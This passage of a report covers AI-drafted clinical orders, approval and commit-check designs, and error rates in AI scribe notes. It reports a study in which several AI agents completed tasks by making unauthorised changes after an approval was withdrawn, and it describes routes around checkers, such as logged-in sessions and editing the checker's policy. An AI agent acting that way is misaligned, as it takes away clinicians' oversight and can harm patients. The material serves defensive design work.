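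"Must review" can mean that the EHR will not release an order until a clinician signs it, or that the clinician has a duty to read the draft. A signature button enforces signing but only encourages reading, which no software can verify. Neither meaning establishes whether the component that drafts the orders could also submit them, so a hospital that wants write isolation has to ask the vendor about that component's permissions.

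### How Hyperscribe turns speech into draft commands

Canvas Medical, a smaller EHR company in San Francisco, has published far more about how its drafting tool, Hyperscribe, works. Hyperscribe turns the audio of a visit into *commands*, Canvas's term for structured entries such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a laboratory order. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages that the software repeats for each short segment of audio.

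1. It transcribes the audio and labels who is speaking.
2. It picks out instructions from the transcript and matches each to a type of command that Canvas supports.
3. It fills in the details of each instruction in a fixed format, with standard codes for drugs and diagnoses.
4. It combines those details with the patient's chart and builds the command.

Suppose a physician tells a patient, "Let's start you on potassium tablets and repeat the blood test on Friday." The second stage should find two instructions, a prescription and a laboratory order. The third should find the code for potassium chloride but leave out the dose, since nobody mentioned one. Hyperscribe withholds most of the chart at this stage so that the model does not fill a gap in the conversation with something from an old note. Each round may revise commands from earlier rounds, so a later remark can change an earlier draft.

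Hyperscribe can use only a fixed set of commands, which limits the kinds of mistake it can make. It cannot invent a new type of entry, but it can put the wrong drug or dose into a valid one. Canvas Medical's *Which commands does Hyperscribe support?* lists more than thirty command types, including prescriptions, refills, imaging orders and allergies, so serious errors are still possible.

To test Hyperscribe, Shah and colleagues assembled 823 cases, 736 from real visits by 168 patients and 87 synthetic. Twenty clinicians wrote the scoring guides, two for each case. Each guide lists what a good note for that visit should contain and weights each item by importance. The team accepted a guide only if it always scored the note the clinician had picked as best above the one picked as worst. A language model then used the guides to score ten notes per case from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe.

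The median score rose from 84.0% for the first version to 94.7% for the fifth, and the last two versions stayed close to that. Nearly all of the gain came in one step, when the team switched to newer language models. The three versions before the switch had better prompts, stricter formats and a different way of finding instructions, but scored no higher than the first. Judging by these scores, most of the improvement came from the models and little from Canvas's engineering.

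Even with a median score of 95%, the drafts leave physicians a good deal to correct. In the later versions, a quarter of the notes scored about 80% or less. The scores are also least reliable for treatment plans, including changes to medication, because the clinicians found it hard to write scoring criteria for them. These are the parts of a draft that can do the most harm. Canvas, which had a stake in the results, paid for the study and employed or contracted the people who built the tool and ran the analysis.

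Of 107 comments from users in live practice between September and December 2025, 42 concerned failures to produce proper commands, often a plan that was too short. In one visit, Hyperscribe recorded the psychiatric history of a patient's father as the patient's own. Some problems needed longer investigation, and Shah and colleagues give the example of one patient's data contaminating another's, from an unclear cause. The share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December, after the team changed its prompts and transcription service. The comments came from early adopters who chose to write in, so these percentages are not error rates.

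### What makes a Canvas command final

A Canvas command becomes final when someone *commits* it, normally by clicking a coloured button beside it. The only exception in Canvas Medical's *Introduction to Commands* is the reason for the visit, which counts as committed from the start. Canvas does not send a prescription or laboratory order before the commit. Nobody can delete a committed command; users can only mark it as an error, which leaves it in the note with a line through it. Canvas Medical's *Can I edit my note during my Hyperscribe session?* tells clinicians to wait until Hyperscribe is ready for review, then check the commands, edit them and commit each one.

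Software can commit commands too. In Canvas Medical's *Commands*, a reference for programmers, an extension to the EHR can create an assessment of a diagnosis and commit it in the same step, without anyone clicking. Canvas ignores that option for prescriptions, refills, referrals and orders, but the reference also provides a `sign` method that turns a waiting imaging order or referral into a final one. A separate `send` method transmits laboratory orders and prescriptions. Canvas describes it as sending a signed command, which suggests that a signature has to come first. However, Canvas Medical's *Writing Commands Over HTTP*, a guide for connecting outside software, lists sending as the action that finishes a prescription.

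Hyperscribe leaves the commit to the clinician, but its underlying platform does not require every extension to do so. A practice that wants write isolation would have to check which of these methods an AI extension can call. It can do this for Hyperscribe because the source code is public. The practice can also add validation rules that block a commit and display the reason, for example when a clinician prescribes potassium for a patient who has had no recent kidney test.

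Canvas sensibly advises programmers to leave an entry uncommitted in most cases, so that "your endpoint proposes and the provider completes", and to commit at once only when nobody needs to check the entry, as with a reading from a device. Under that advice, an AI-drafted diagnosis should wait for a clinician to commit it, even though the software could.

### Who can see a draft before the signature

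A draft can influence care before anyone signs it if other people or programs can see it. A nurse who notices a pending potassium order might reasonably start preparing the dose. Hiding drafts from everyone except the author avoids this but also prevents a pharmacist from spotting a mistake early. A compromise is to show drafts to people who help prepare orders and keep them off the lists that nurses and pharmacists work from.

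Programs need the same care. IHE, an organisation that writes guides to using health data standards, advises that decision-support software consider an order's status before including the drug in its reasoning. But one of the sample searches in the CDS Hooks specification asks for all of a patient's medication requests without filtering them by status. If a second AI tool ran such a search and received the unsigned potassium order, it might conclude that the patient was already on treatment and withdraw its own warning. The first tool's draft would then have delayed treatment instead of speeding it up.

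### Prefilled doses and default buttons

A prefilled order saves typing and avoids slips such as a misplaced decimal point. It also makes accepting the order the easiest choice. CDS Hooks lets a program label one suggestion as recommended, and the EHR may then preselect it. Canvas Medical's *Managing Medication Commands* explains that a refill in Canvas copies every detail of the previous prescription, and that the main button becomes "Sign & Send" as soon as the order names a pharmacy. Canvas also fills in the patient's preferred pharmacy automatically. A physician who accepts all the defaults can send the draft to the pharmacy in two clicks, one to review and one to sign and send.

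Defaults based on habit deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. Oracle's drafts draw on the physician's favourites, so a physician who normally gives 40 millimoles will probably see 40 millimoles in the draft. That dose will look right because it is familiar, even when it is wrong for a patient with failing kidneys. Finding out how often physicians catch such errors takes experiments.

One remedy is to leave the most important field blank. Canvas lets software create a command with most of its fields blank, and a clinician must complete the required ones before committing it. An AI system could fill in the drug, route and pharmacy, show its suggested dose beside the order, and leave the physician to enter the number. The physician then has to do some of the thinking that a complete draft lets them skip. This adds a few seconds per order, so it makes more sense for potassium than for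 a repeat blood test.

### Signing in batches and accepting by silence

How orders are grouped determines whether a physician can refuse one of them. FHIR offers two main ways to group requests. Requests that share an identifier each keep their own status, so a physician can, for example, activate a blood test and reject a potassium order. A `RequestOrchestration` is a single package with one status, and any change to that status applies to everything inside it.

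CDS Hooks has a similar problem on a smaller scale. In version 2.0.1, selecting a suggestion selects every action within it, so one click could add orders for potassium, magnesium and a repeat test. The working version of 3.0.0 adds a setting that lets the user choose among the actions, but the default is still to select all of them. For AI drafts, it is safer to have the user decide on each order separately, with group approval only for items that would do little harm if wrong.

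An EHR could automatically activate a draft if nobody rejects it within, say, 12 hours, which would keep unsigned drafts from piling up. But unread drafts would then take effect just as approved ones do, and drafts are most likely to go unread on the busiest days. The timer also ends write isolation, because the AI system can activate an order by saving a draft that nobody rejects. In CDS Hooks, by contrast, when a user ignores a card, the EHR does not apply the suggestion and does not report the card as accepted or overridden.

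A hospital with too many old drafts can let unsigned ones expire after a set time. HL7 gives "expired" as an example of a reason for revoking an order. If the patient still needs potassium the next day, the AI system can draft a new order from the new blood test.

### Who may sign, and how they prove it

Requiring a signature offers little protection if the wrong people can sign. Canvas Medical's *Can non-prescribing staff send prescriptions on the behalf of prescribers?*, from March 2026, explains that a staff member can fill in a prescription, choose a prescriber from the list, and click "Sign and Send" unless the practice sets extra restrictions. An AI draft could therefore reach a pharmacy under a physician's name without any physician having seen it. ICANotes' *How to Set Up E-Prescribing for a Staff User*, from a maker of EHRs for mental health practices, describes one permission to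 prescribe on a provider's behalf and a separate one to queue medications for the provider's approval. The second suits AI drafts better because the staff who check them cannot also release them.

Controlled drugs, such as opioids, get stronger protection. In Canvas, the prescriber has to enter a passphrase and a one-time password from a personal device, then select the prescription and sign it in a separate window. If a note contains several controlled drugs, a new window opens for each, so the prescriber can't sign them all together. SUNY Downstate's *Rx Writer Working with Prescriptions*, a guide for staff at a New York hospital, describes much the same procedure, in which the one-time password comes from an app or a telephone.

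Requiring a code from a separate device does more for write isolation than requiring an ordinary click, because software running in a physician's logged-in session can press "Sign & Send" but cannot supply the code. Potassium chloride is not a controlled drug, so orders for it usually lack this protection, and requiring a code for every order would be too disruptive on a busy ward. A hospital could reserve the requirement for a short list of dangerous orders, such as concentrated potassium given into a vein. Even then, the code proves only that the prescriber was there to enter it, not that they checked the dose.

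## Checking the approval at the moment of writing

A signature protects the patient only if the order that takes effect is the one the physician signed and the reasons for signing it still hold. Some time always passes between the approval and the write, perhaps a few milliseconds, or an hour if a pharmacist has to look at the order first. Because of this gap, a component other than the AI system runs a *commit check* just before the write to test whether a valid approval covers exactly the entry about to be written.

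### What can go wrong after a click on "approve"

The approval click may have no technical connection to the write. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that the person who approved a code change typically used to hold the login that carried it out. An AI agent may now hold that login while the person reviews the change on another screen, so the agent can make the change without the approval. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a benchmark for clinical AI agents, gives them this kind of access through tools that create medication orders directly on a test server, which is harmless there but would not be in a live EHR.

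The written entry may also differ from the approved one, or the facts behind the approval may change. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories, which are vendors' public notices of flaws, from three AI agent products. All 17 flaws have been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the product did. For example, a person approved an action on one machine and the product carried it out on another, or the screen showed only part of what the person was approving. In the other five, the approval was sound at first, but the product kept relying on it after something changed, such as a script or the organisation's policy. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, so the 17 are evidence that such failures occur in software people use, but not of how often they occur.

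### Keeping the write credential out of the AI's reach

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a design called guarded commits, which starts with *credential confinement*. Only one component, the commit adapter, holds the password, key or token that permits the write. The AI system can request a write from the adapter but cannot make one itself. In a hospital, the adapter would hold the permission to turn a potassium order from a draft into an active order.

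Bindschaedler and colleagues describe three ways to confine a credential, which an organisation can combine:

- A separate service issues a short-lived token that works for one step of one transaction and one exact version of the content, and gives it only to the adapter.
- The network stops the AI system from reaching the write interface, so every request has to pass through a proxy that checks the approval.
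- The operating system cuts the AI's tools off from the credential and leaves them one channel for requesting a write.

The arrangement works only if there is no other route to the write interface. Coding agents often have one because they run commands with access to the user's own credentials. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it to each organisation to close such routes, and their guarantee does not hold until the organisation has done so.

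### The approval ledger and the four conditions

The adapter must also be able to test the approval, so Guarded commits stores each one as a structured record in an *append-only ledger*, where software can add records but cannot alter old ones. Each record holds the reviewer's identity and credentials, the evidence the reviewer saw, the version of the policy, and a *hash* of the approved content. A hash is a short code computed from the content, and it changes if even one digit of the dose changes. A log entry that a physician clicked "approve" at 08:30 does not identify the dose, the evidence on the screen or the rules in force. Auditors can also use the ledger records later.

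When a transaction starts, a separate manager fixes the policy version and the part of the ledger that the transaction may rely on. The adapter then writes only if four conditions hold:

1. The approval belongs to the route that the work actually took. Each permitted route to the write specifies a type of approval and the steps that may supply it. The recorded route must match exactly one of these specifications and include a completed approval that satisfies it. If a hospital requires a senior physician's approval for concentrated potassium into a vein, an approval from the route for tablets does not count.
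2. The reviewer decided under the rules that the adapter is applying. The approval record must carry the same policy version and the same ledger position that the manager fixed at the start.
3. The content is what the reviewer approved. The hash of the order about to be written must equal the hash in the approval record. If the physician changes 40 millimoles to 20, the record holds three hashes, for the original order, the edit and the result. Applying the edit to the original must produce the result, and the adapter may write only the result.
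4. Any reused or automatic approval meets its own tests. To reuse an earlier decision, the software must show that the policy is the same, the circumstances are equivalent and the earlier reviewer's credentials are still sufficient. It must then add a new record that traces back to the original decision. An automatic approval must pass the checks that its rule specifies.

If a condition fails, the adapter blocks the write, and the software may ask a person for a new decision. A hospital that wants write isolation should switch off both options in the fourth condition, because under either option no person has approved the particular order.

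Bindschaedler and colleagues used 999 synthetic workflow plans to test the part of the design that checks routes. Some plans were sound, and others had a missing approval step, the wrong type of step, or a step that covered only some of the routes. The software accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. The algorithm's designers chose the faults, and the test did not include any attempts to bypass the adapter.

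They also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 public traces. These came from 33,056 code changes written by AI agents, 236,532 machine translations that people edited for Wikipedia, and 1,447 suggestions from a writing assistant. Replaying the record reproduced the right hash in all 252,386 cases where the data included the content. None of the datasets contained proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the replay could not test that part of the design on real data.

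The replay gives good reason to be wary of reusing approvals. Reusing decisions when the circumstances matched exactly would have avoided 72% of the reviews of writing suggestions, but about 38% of the reused decisions differed from what the person had decided. A rule that let short, low-risk translations skip review did worse, differing from the person's decision in roughly 63% of the cases it added.

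Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare guarded commits with an approval system in use, such as GitHub's system for protecting code. Their results therefore support the claim that organisations can build and replay such records, but do not measure how many bad writes the design would prevent.

None of the four conditions requires that the evidence behind a new approval still be true. The ledger preserves the potassium reading that the physician saw, but the adapter does not check for a newer one.

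### One complete, current justification

Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization*, which requires at least one complete and current justification for the exact effect at the moment of writing. CommitGate, the software that applies it, gathers evidence from the systems that own each fact and looks for a justification that meets this requirement. The component that performs the write then confirms the result as part of the write.

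A justification $J$ is valid when

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Valid}_\Pi(x,J) \equiv{} & \text{Shape}_\Pi(J) \wedge \text{Trusted}_\Pi(J) \wedge \text{Coherent}(J) \\
& \wedge \text{Live}_\sigma(g_J,c) \wedge \text{Current}_\sigma(P_J) \wedge \text{Ready}_\sigma(O_J) \\
& \wedge \text{Bound}(b_J,c) \wedge \text{Eligible}_\sigma(e_J)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\Pi$ is the organisation's policy, and $x$ combines $\sigma$, the state of all the relevant records at that instant, with $c$, the exact effect requested. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", so every term has to be true. For a potassium order, the terms work out like this:

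| Term | What it requires | Potassium order |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Every kind of evidence that the policy demands is present once | The approval, the blood result and the order details are all there |
| Trusted | Each piece comes from a system entitled to supply it | The result comes from the laboratory system, not from the AI |
| Coherent | All the pieces belong to the same justification | The result is the one that this approval relied on |
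| Live | The approval $g_J$ is in force and names the exact effect | The physician has not withdrawn the approval for this patient, drug and dose |
| Current | The facts $P_J$ behind the approval still hold | No newer result has replaced the reading |
| Ready | The earlier steps $O_J$ are complete | The pharmacist has finished any required review |
| Bound | The evidence $b_J$ ties the request to the approved effect | The software is about to write the same dose by the same route |
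| Eligible | The path $e_J$ to the write is still open | Nobody has cancelled the task |

If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of justifications available, the write may go ahead when

$$\text{CTA}_\Pi(x,\mathcal{C}) \equiv \exists J \in \mathcal{C}.\ \text{Valid}_\Pi(x,J)$$

At least one justification in the set must pass every test. If one physician withdraws an approval but a colleague has separately approved the same order based on current facts, the order can proceed.

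The Coherent term prevents a less obvious mistake, which is combining one physician's approval with the evidence for another's. Suppose Dr Adams approves 40 millimoles based on a reading of 3.0. A new reading of 3.4 arrives, and Dr Brown approves the same dose based on it but then withdraws her approval. Dr Adams's approval is still live, and the reading in Dr Brown's justification is still current. A program that checked each item separately would find a live approval and a current reading and write the order, although no physician currently approves that dose at 3.4. Santos-Grueiro found this kind of mixing only in constructed cases, not in the 17 advisories.

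If software checks the physician's approval and then writes the entry, the physician can withdraw approval in between. The check and the write therefore have to be one indivisible step, for instance under a lock that prevents other changes until both are done. Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that in a model of the system every write made through such a step has a valid justification. The proof assumes that the systems supplying the evidence do not falsify it and that every write goes through this step.

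A single lock cannot cover two systems with different owners. For such systems, CommitGate has the approval system issue a reservation, a short-lived permit for one exact effect, which the write uses up. A reservation remains usable until it expires, even if the physician withdraws the approval, so a short lifetime is safer. In tests on cloud computers with separate targets, about 96% of writes finished within a limit of 100 milliseconds, and almost all within 300.

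### A new potassium result before the write

Suppose a patient's potassium is 3.0 millimoles per litre at 08:10. At 08:30 a physician approves 40 millimoles of potassium chloride by mouth, and the order waits for a pharmacist. At 09:05 a new result of 5.2 arrives, perhaps because the patient received potassium in the emergency department. This level is around the top of the normal range, so another 40 millimoles could do harm. At 09:06 the software tries to activate the order.

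| Safeguard | What it tests | What happens at 09:06 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain approval | Whether someone clicked "approve" | The order takes effect |
| Version check on the order | Whether anyone has changed the draft since the software read it | The draft is the same, so the order takes effect |
| Full commit check | Whether the approval, the order and the potassium reading still agree | The reading has changed, so the software refuses the write |

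The middle row describes a common feature of health software. Google Cloud's *Prevent FHIR resource conflicts using ETags* explains that a server gives each version of a record a tag. A program updating the record sends back the tag it last received, and the server rejects the update if that tag is out of date. The NHS requires this check on Spine, its national data service, according to its *How resources are updated on Spine endpoints using the ReST API*. The check prevents two people from overwriting each other's changes to an order. But the potassium result is a separate record with its own version, so a new result doesn't change the order's tag.

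Santos-Grueiro's experiments had the same outcome. When someone withdrew an approval but the record stayed the same, the version check let the write through in every run. Rereading both systems before the write caught earlier withdrawals but missed those made just after the rereading. CommitGate with a reservation refused the write in both cases.

The full check works only if the hospital has listed the potassium result among the facts the approval depends on and has decided what counts as a relevant change. A rule that no newer result may exist would needlessly block the order after a new reading of 3.1. A rule that the latest reading must be below 3.5 would allow the order at 3.1 and block it at 5.2. The second rule is better for this drug, but a clinician has to choose the threshold and someone has to keep it up to date.

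The hospital also needs a rule for what happens after a refusal. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* distinguishes *hold*, which applies when a required condition is still unresolved, from *escalate*, which applies when someone with authority has to make another decision. A pending kidney test would justify a hold, but a potassium of 5.2 calls for escalation because waiting will not make the old approval suitable again.

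### What AI agents do when an approval changes

A capable AI system might notice the new result and stop by itself. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that involved changing records on local services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent then received no signal, a notice of the change, or a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the number of runs without a commit check in which the agent finished the task by making an unauthorised change.

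| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter blocked some of the requests. In the runs without a signal, the agents often had no way to discover a withdrawn approval, so those numbers partly reflect the design of the test. But the agents could have discovered 14 of the changes by rereading the records, and every model still made unauthorised changes in more than half of those cases.

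Notices worked very well for the three strongest models, so a hospital should send its AI system new results promptly. The status tool helped much less because most models rarely used it after the change. Neither notices nor the tool can help when the change comes after the agent's last chance to check.

A further test used LangChain, a software framework for building AI agents. Its approval feature pauses the agent until a person responds, then carries out the approved action without rereading the approval or the record. Santos-Grueiro changed the facts during the pause in 23 runs. LangChain on its own made all 28 of the resulting writes without valid authority, while CommitGate refused all 28 in matching runs. The model had no turn between the change and the write, so a better model would not have prevented these writes. After the refusals, the four larger models reread the records and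 made 19 authorised writes and no unauthorised ones.

CommitGate took an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler program applying the same policy. The whole sequence of checking, reserving and writing took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, a delay a physician would not notice.

Unnecessary refusals are a more serious problem. In one LangChain case, a person approved two changes to the same record together. The first change gave the record a new version, which invalidated the approval for the second. A hospital that tied each approval to the version of the whole chart would often have this problem, since a potassium order would cancel the approval for a magnesium order that the physician signed with it. Santos-Grueiro found that tying approvals only to the relevant facts let all nine harmless test cases through, whereas cancelling approvals after any change in the service blocked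 all nine.

Each refusal also gives a person another request to answer. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists repeated approval requests among the field's open problems. It suggests that software should not ask again when several steps carry out one decision a person has already approved. A physician who approves a potassium order, for example, should not have to approve the message that sends it to the pharmacy.

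### Preventing a second write from one approval

A valid approval can also do harm if the software uses it twice. Suppose the adapter sends the potassium order and the connection fails before the EHR replies. The adapter can't determine whether the order went through. If it resends the order, the patient may end up with two orders for 40 millimoles.

Bindschaedler and colleagues have the adapter attach an identifier derived from the approval record to each attempt, so the receiving system can recognise a repeat if it checks for one. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a stricter method, in which the software marks the approval as used just before it starts the write. If the software crashes after that, the approval stays used, so the patient may miss a dose until someone notices but will not receive two. For potassium, a missed tablet is usually the safer mistake, as long as the failure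 appears on somebody's worklist.

### A supplier's bank details change after approval

The same gap exists in payments. Suppose that at 14:00 a finance manager approves a payment of €18,400 to a supplier, for release that evening. The payment record contains the supplier's number, but the bank account is stored in a separate supplier record. At 16:00 a clerk changes the bank account after a fraudster, posing as the supplier, emails new details.

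With a plain approval, the money goes to the fraudster. A version check on the payment record doesn't prevent this, because the amount and the supplier's number haven't changed. A full commit check refuses the payment if the approval covers the account number or depends on the supplier record staying unchanged. The refusal gives the manager a reason to call the supplier.

European law already requires part of this for many electronic payments. Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the code that proves the payer's consent to be specific to the amount and the payee, and any change to either invalidates it. The bank may accept each code only once. But for a batch of payments, the code covers the total amount and the list of payees. On that wording, moving €5,000 from one supplier in the batch to another would not invalidate the code. Article 17 also lets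 banks exempt some dedicated corporate payment systems if regulators are satisfied that those systems are equally secure, so a company cannot assume that its evening payment run has this protection.

The United States has a similar rule for prescriptions of controlled drugs. Under eCFR's *Electronic prescription application requirements*, the prescriber must review a prescription again if its key details change after the prescriber has marked it as ready. If anyone alters the required information after the signature, the software must cancel the prescription. These rules tie the approval to the content, as the third condition of guarded commits does, but they do not require the software to look for a new blood test.

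### ClinGuard's rules for clinical actions

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, apply this kind of checking to hospital work. ClinGuard, which comes mostly from researchers at Duke University, is a layer of fixed rules between an AI system and the EHR. The AI system proposes an action, and ClinGuard passes it through five gates in order:

1. Does the AI system have permission to see these data and propose this action?
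2. Does every claim point to a source in the record?
3. Does the action meet the hospital's requirements and avoid its prohibitions?
4. Is the proposal complete and consistent?
5. How risky is it, who is responsible for it, and who has to sign?

The first failure stops the process. ClinGuard then returns the proposal for revision, or blocks it and alerts a person. High-risk orders stay drafts until an authorised clinician signs them.

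The rules use measurable facts where possible. In Wu and colleagues' example, a patient counts as unstable if average blood pressure stays below 65 millimetres of mercury for more than 15 minutes, among other criteria. If the data are missing, the result is "unknown", which sends the case to a senior physician and never counts as approval. Before a rule can block anything, it must pass tests with cases it should catch, cases it should let through, and cases where it should decline to answer. For a rule about potassium and kidney function, these might be a patient with failing kidneys, one with healthy kidneys, and one with no recent kidney test.

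Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard on 300 proposals, 200 based on synthetic patients and 100 on real hospital records. They damaged each proposal in five ways. ClinGuard caught all 300 cases that relied on an out-of-date snapshot of the patient's data, and nearly all the invented policies, skipped steps and false reports of completion. It scored lower on missing prerequisites because the undamaged proposals already lacked the same document. The rule and record-keeping steps took about a tenth of a second of the roughly 25 seconds for the whole process.

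These results don't show how ClinGuard would perform in a working hospital system. Wu and colleagues derived the faults from ClinGuard's own rules, and their main example concerned places in nursing facilities, not drug orders. ClinGuard approved none of the proposals in the 674 load-test transactions with full measurements, partly because the data lacked required documents, so the tests can't show how often it would let a good order through. The researchers also haven't built the connection that would write to a commercial EHR, so they could not test what happens when a result arrives between the approval and the write. Three of them have applied for a patent on the methods.

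### What a commit check cannot catch

A commit check tests only the facts that the policy lists. If the policy doesn't list kidney function, the check will pass a potassium order for a patient with failing kidneys, just as a fixed dose limit would. CommitGate always requires an approval and a match with the exact effect, but the organisation has to add any other fact it wants checked. If it listed every fact, irrelevant changes would block good orders.

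The listed facts may also be wrong. Gerlach and Fischer, whose gateway for medical devices rejects old data, note that a correct format and a recent timestamp do not show that a sensor works or that a reading belongs to the right patient. In the potassium example, the 5.2 could be falsely high because blood cells burst in the sample tube and released potassium. The check would then block an order that the patient needs.

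A write can avoid the check through the same paths that get around read-only access, such as an old interface or a physician's logged-in session, unless the hospital closes them. Even where no such path exists, guarded commits and CommitGate both assume that the checking software and its sources of evidence can be trusted. Someone who controls the checker can approve any write, and so can an AI system with permission to edit the checker's policy. The US rule on controlled drugs requires two people to take part in changing who may sign prescriptions, and a hospital could require the same for changes to the checker.

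Even when everything works, the check shows that an entry was authorized, not that it is correct, as Tan found with human sign-off in general. A physician's mistaken dose passes if the approval is still valid and the facts have not changed. Likewise, if the fraudster's account number was in the supplier record before the finance manager approved the payment, the payment passes every test and goes to the fraudster.

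### Urgent work and emergency override

A broken checker can block urgent work. ClinGuard *fails closed*, meaning it authorises nothing if it cannot confirm the policy version, reach its approval component or write to its ledger. This prevents unauthorised orders during a fault. But a patient with a potassium of 2.1 and an irregular heartbeat needs treatment even if the ledger isn't working, and Wu and colleagues accept that hospitals would need contingency plans.

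The simplest plan is to check only the orders that come through the AI system. If the checker fails, physicians can still treat patients by entering orders by hand in the EHR, as they did before the hospital had the AI system. This is less convenient, but it works as long as staff still know how to place the orders and the manual screens don't depend on the same checker.

If every order passes through the check, the hospital needs an emergency override. The AI system must not be able to use the override or hold its credentials, because either would let it write without approval. A reasonable override would cover one order and expire within minutes. A clinician would have to log in personally and give a short reason, which a colleague would review afterwards. The override should skip only the part of the check that has failed. If the ledger is down, for example, the physician should still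 see the latest potassium result.

Hospitals need to monitor overrides, because busy staff will use them routinely if the check often blocks good orders. In ClinGuard's design, a high override rate is a sign that a threshold may be wrong. The hospital then adjusts the threshold in a test mode that takes no action, and clinicians review the results before the adjusted threshold goes into use.

An override can also lead to a duplicate order. Suppose the physician enters the potassium order by hand while the checker is down, and the AI's approved draft is still waiting when the checker recovers. The approval is unused and the latest reading may still be 2.1, so the draft could pass and the patient could get a second dose. The policy should therefore also require that the patient has no other active potassium order.

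## How often reviewers catch errors in AI drafts

A commit check can confirm that a physician approved 40 millimoles of potassium, but it usually relies on the physician to notice that the dose is wrong for the patient. Health authorities also rely on the clinician to catch errors. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Thirteen deal with scribes directly, and the rest cover neighbouring subjects such as medical devices and procurement. A recurring assumption in the documents, which Atiku calls the *drafting fiction*, is that the AI's text stays provisional until a clinician reviews and authenticates it.

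Documents use the word "draft" differently. A leaflet from North East London tells patients that the scribe adds nothing directly to their record. Ontario's privacy commissioner expects the software to flag text that nobody has reviewed and to block its disclosure. An Australian institute asks the clinician to confirm that the note is true, accurate and complete. None of these sources explains how long a proper check takes or how clinicians can keep up when a supplier changes the model. A testing report from South West England found errors in summaries from every product it covered, and found that accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software.

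Atiku chose and coded the documents alone, and studied what they require rather than what happens in clinics. The analysis therefore shows that official guidance relies on review but barely describes it. To find out whether review works, researchers have to count the errors in drafts and how many of them reviewers miss.

### How many drafts contain an error

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and assessed 356 of the AI drafts from their own visits, typically about four hours after the visit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of these drafts left out something the physician would have included and 11.5% contained something the AI had made up. In 5.3%, the physician found an error that could cause serious harm if it stayed in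 the note. One draft, for example, included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. The physicians could report only the errors they noticed, so the true rates may be higher.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations, so it did not depend on anyone's memory of the visit. An AI model searched the resulting 565 notes for possible errors and found 5,898 that looked important. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. The models upheld 618, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one of these.

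Many of the errors would be easy to miss. One note halved a dose of paracetamol, and another changed Cetraben, a skin cream, to cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The scribes had no patient record to consult, which partly explains why they also invented names and dates. Excluding errors in names and dates, the rate falls to 24.8%.

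The rate also depends heavily on the standard for what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the checking model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of candidate errors it upheld in a sample of notes rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. A hospital comparing two vendors' error rates therefore needs to know how each vendor counted errors.

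### Invented content and omissions

*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) argues that omissions are harder for physicians to catch than invented examinations, which appear in the note and can be seen and deleted. If a patient mentions past kidney trouble and the scribe leaves it out, the note still reads well, and the physician will notice the omission only by remembering the remark. The paper adds that automation bias may make matters worse, because physicians who trust the draft have less reason to go back over the visit in their heads.

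Omissions are also common. Fox and colleagues cite earlier audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Their own figure is 23.1%, but they think differences in counting could explain the gap. They found an omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis.

It is less certain that people are worse at catching omissions than factual errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in drafts and asked physicians to review them. According to Fox and colleagues' companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), those physicians caught both kinds about equally often. The evidence that AI reviewers are worse at catching omissions is clearer. Fox and colleagues tested eight AI judge designs by checking whether each scored a flawed note below an otherwise identical sound one, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. The judges did so in 79% to 94%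 of pairs when the flaw was added or altered text, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

Some omissions don't matter. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) audited 50 AI drafts and found six omissions and one invention. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the six cases with omissions, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item. The invention was more serious because it recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This is encouraging, but one invention is too few to estimate how often physicians catch them.

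A reviewer with little time can at least check where errors are most likely. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that scribes most often omitted social and psychological context, normal findings, and patient-reported symptoms. In the notes Fox and colleagues studied, the largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication, which a physician can check against the patient's existing record.

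### What physicians do with wrong advice

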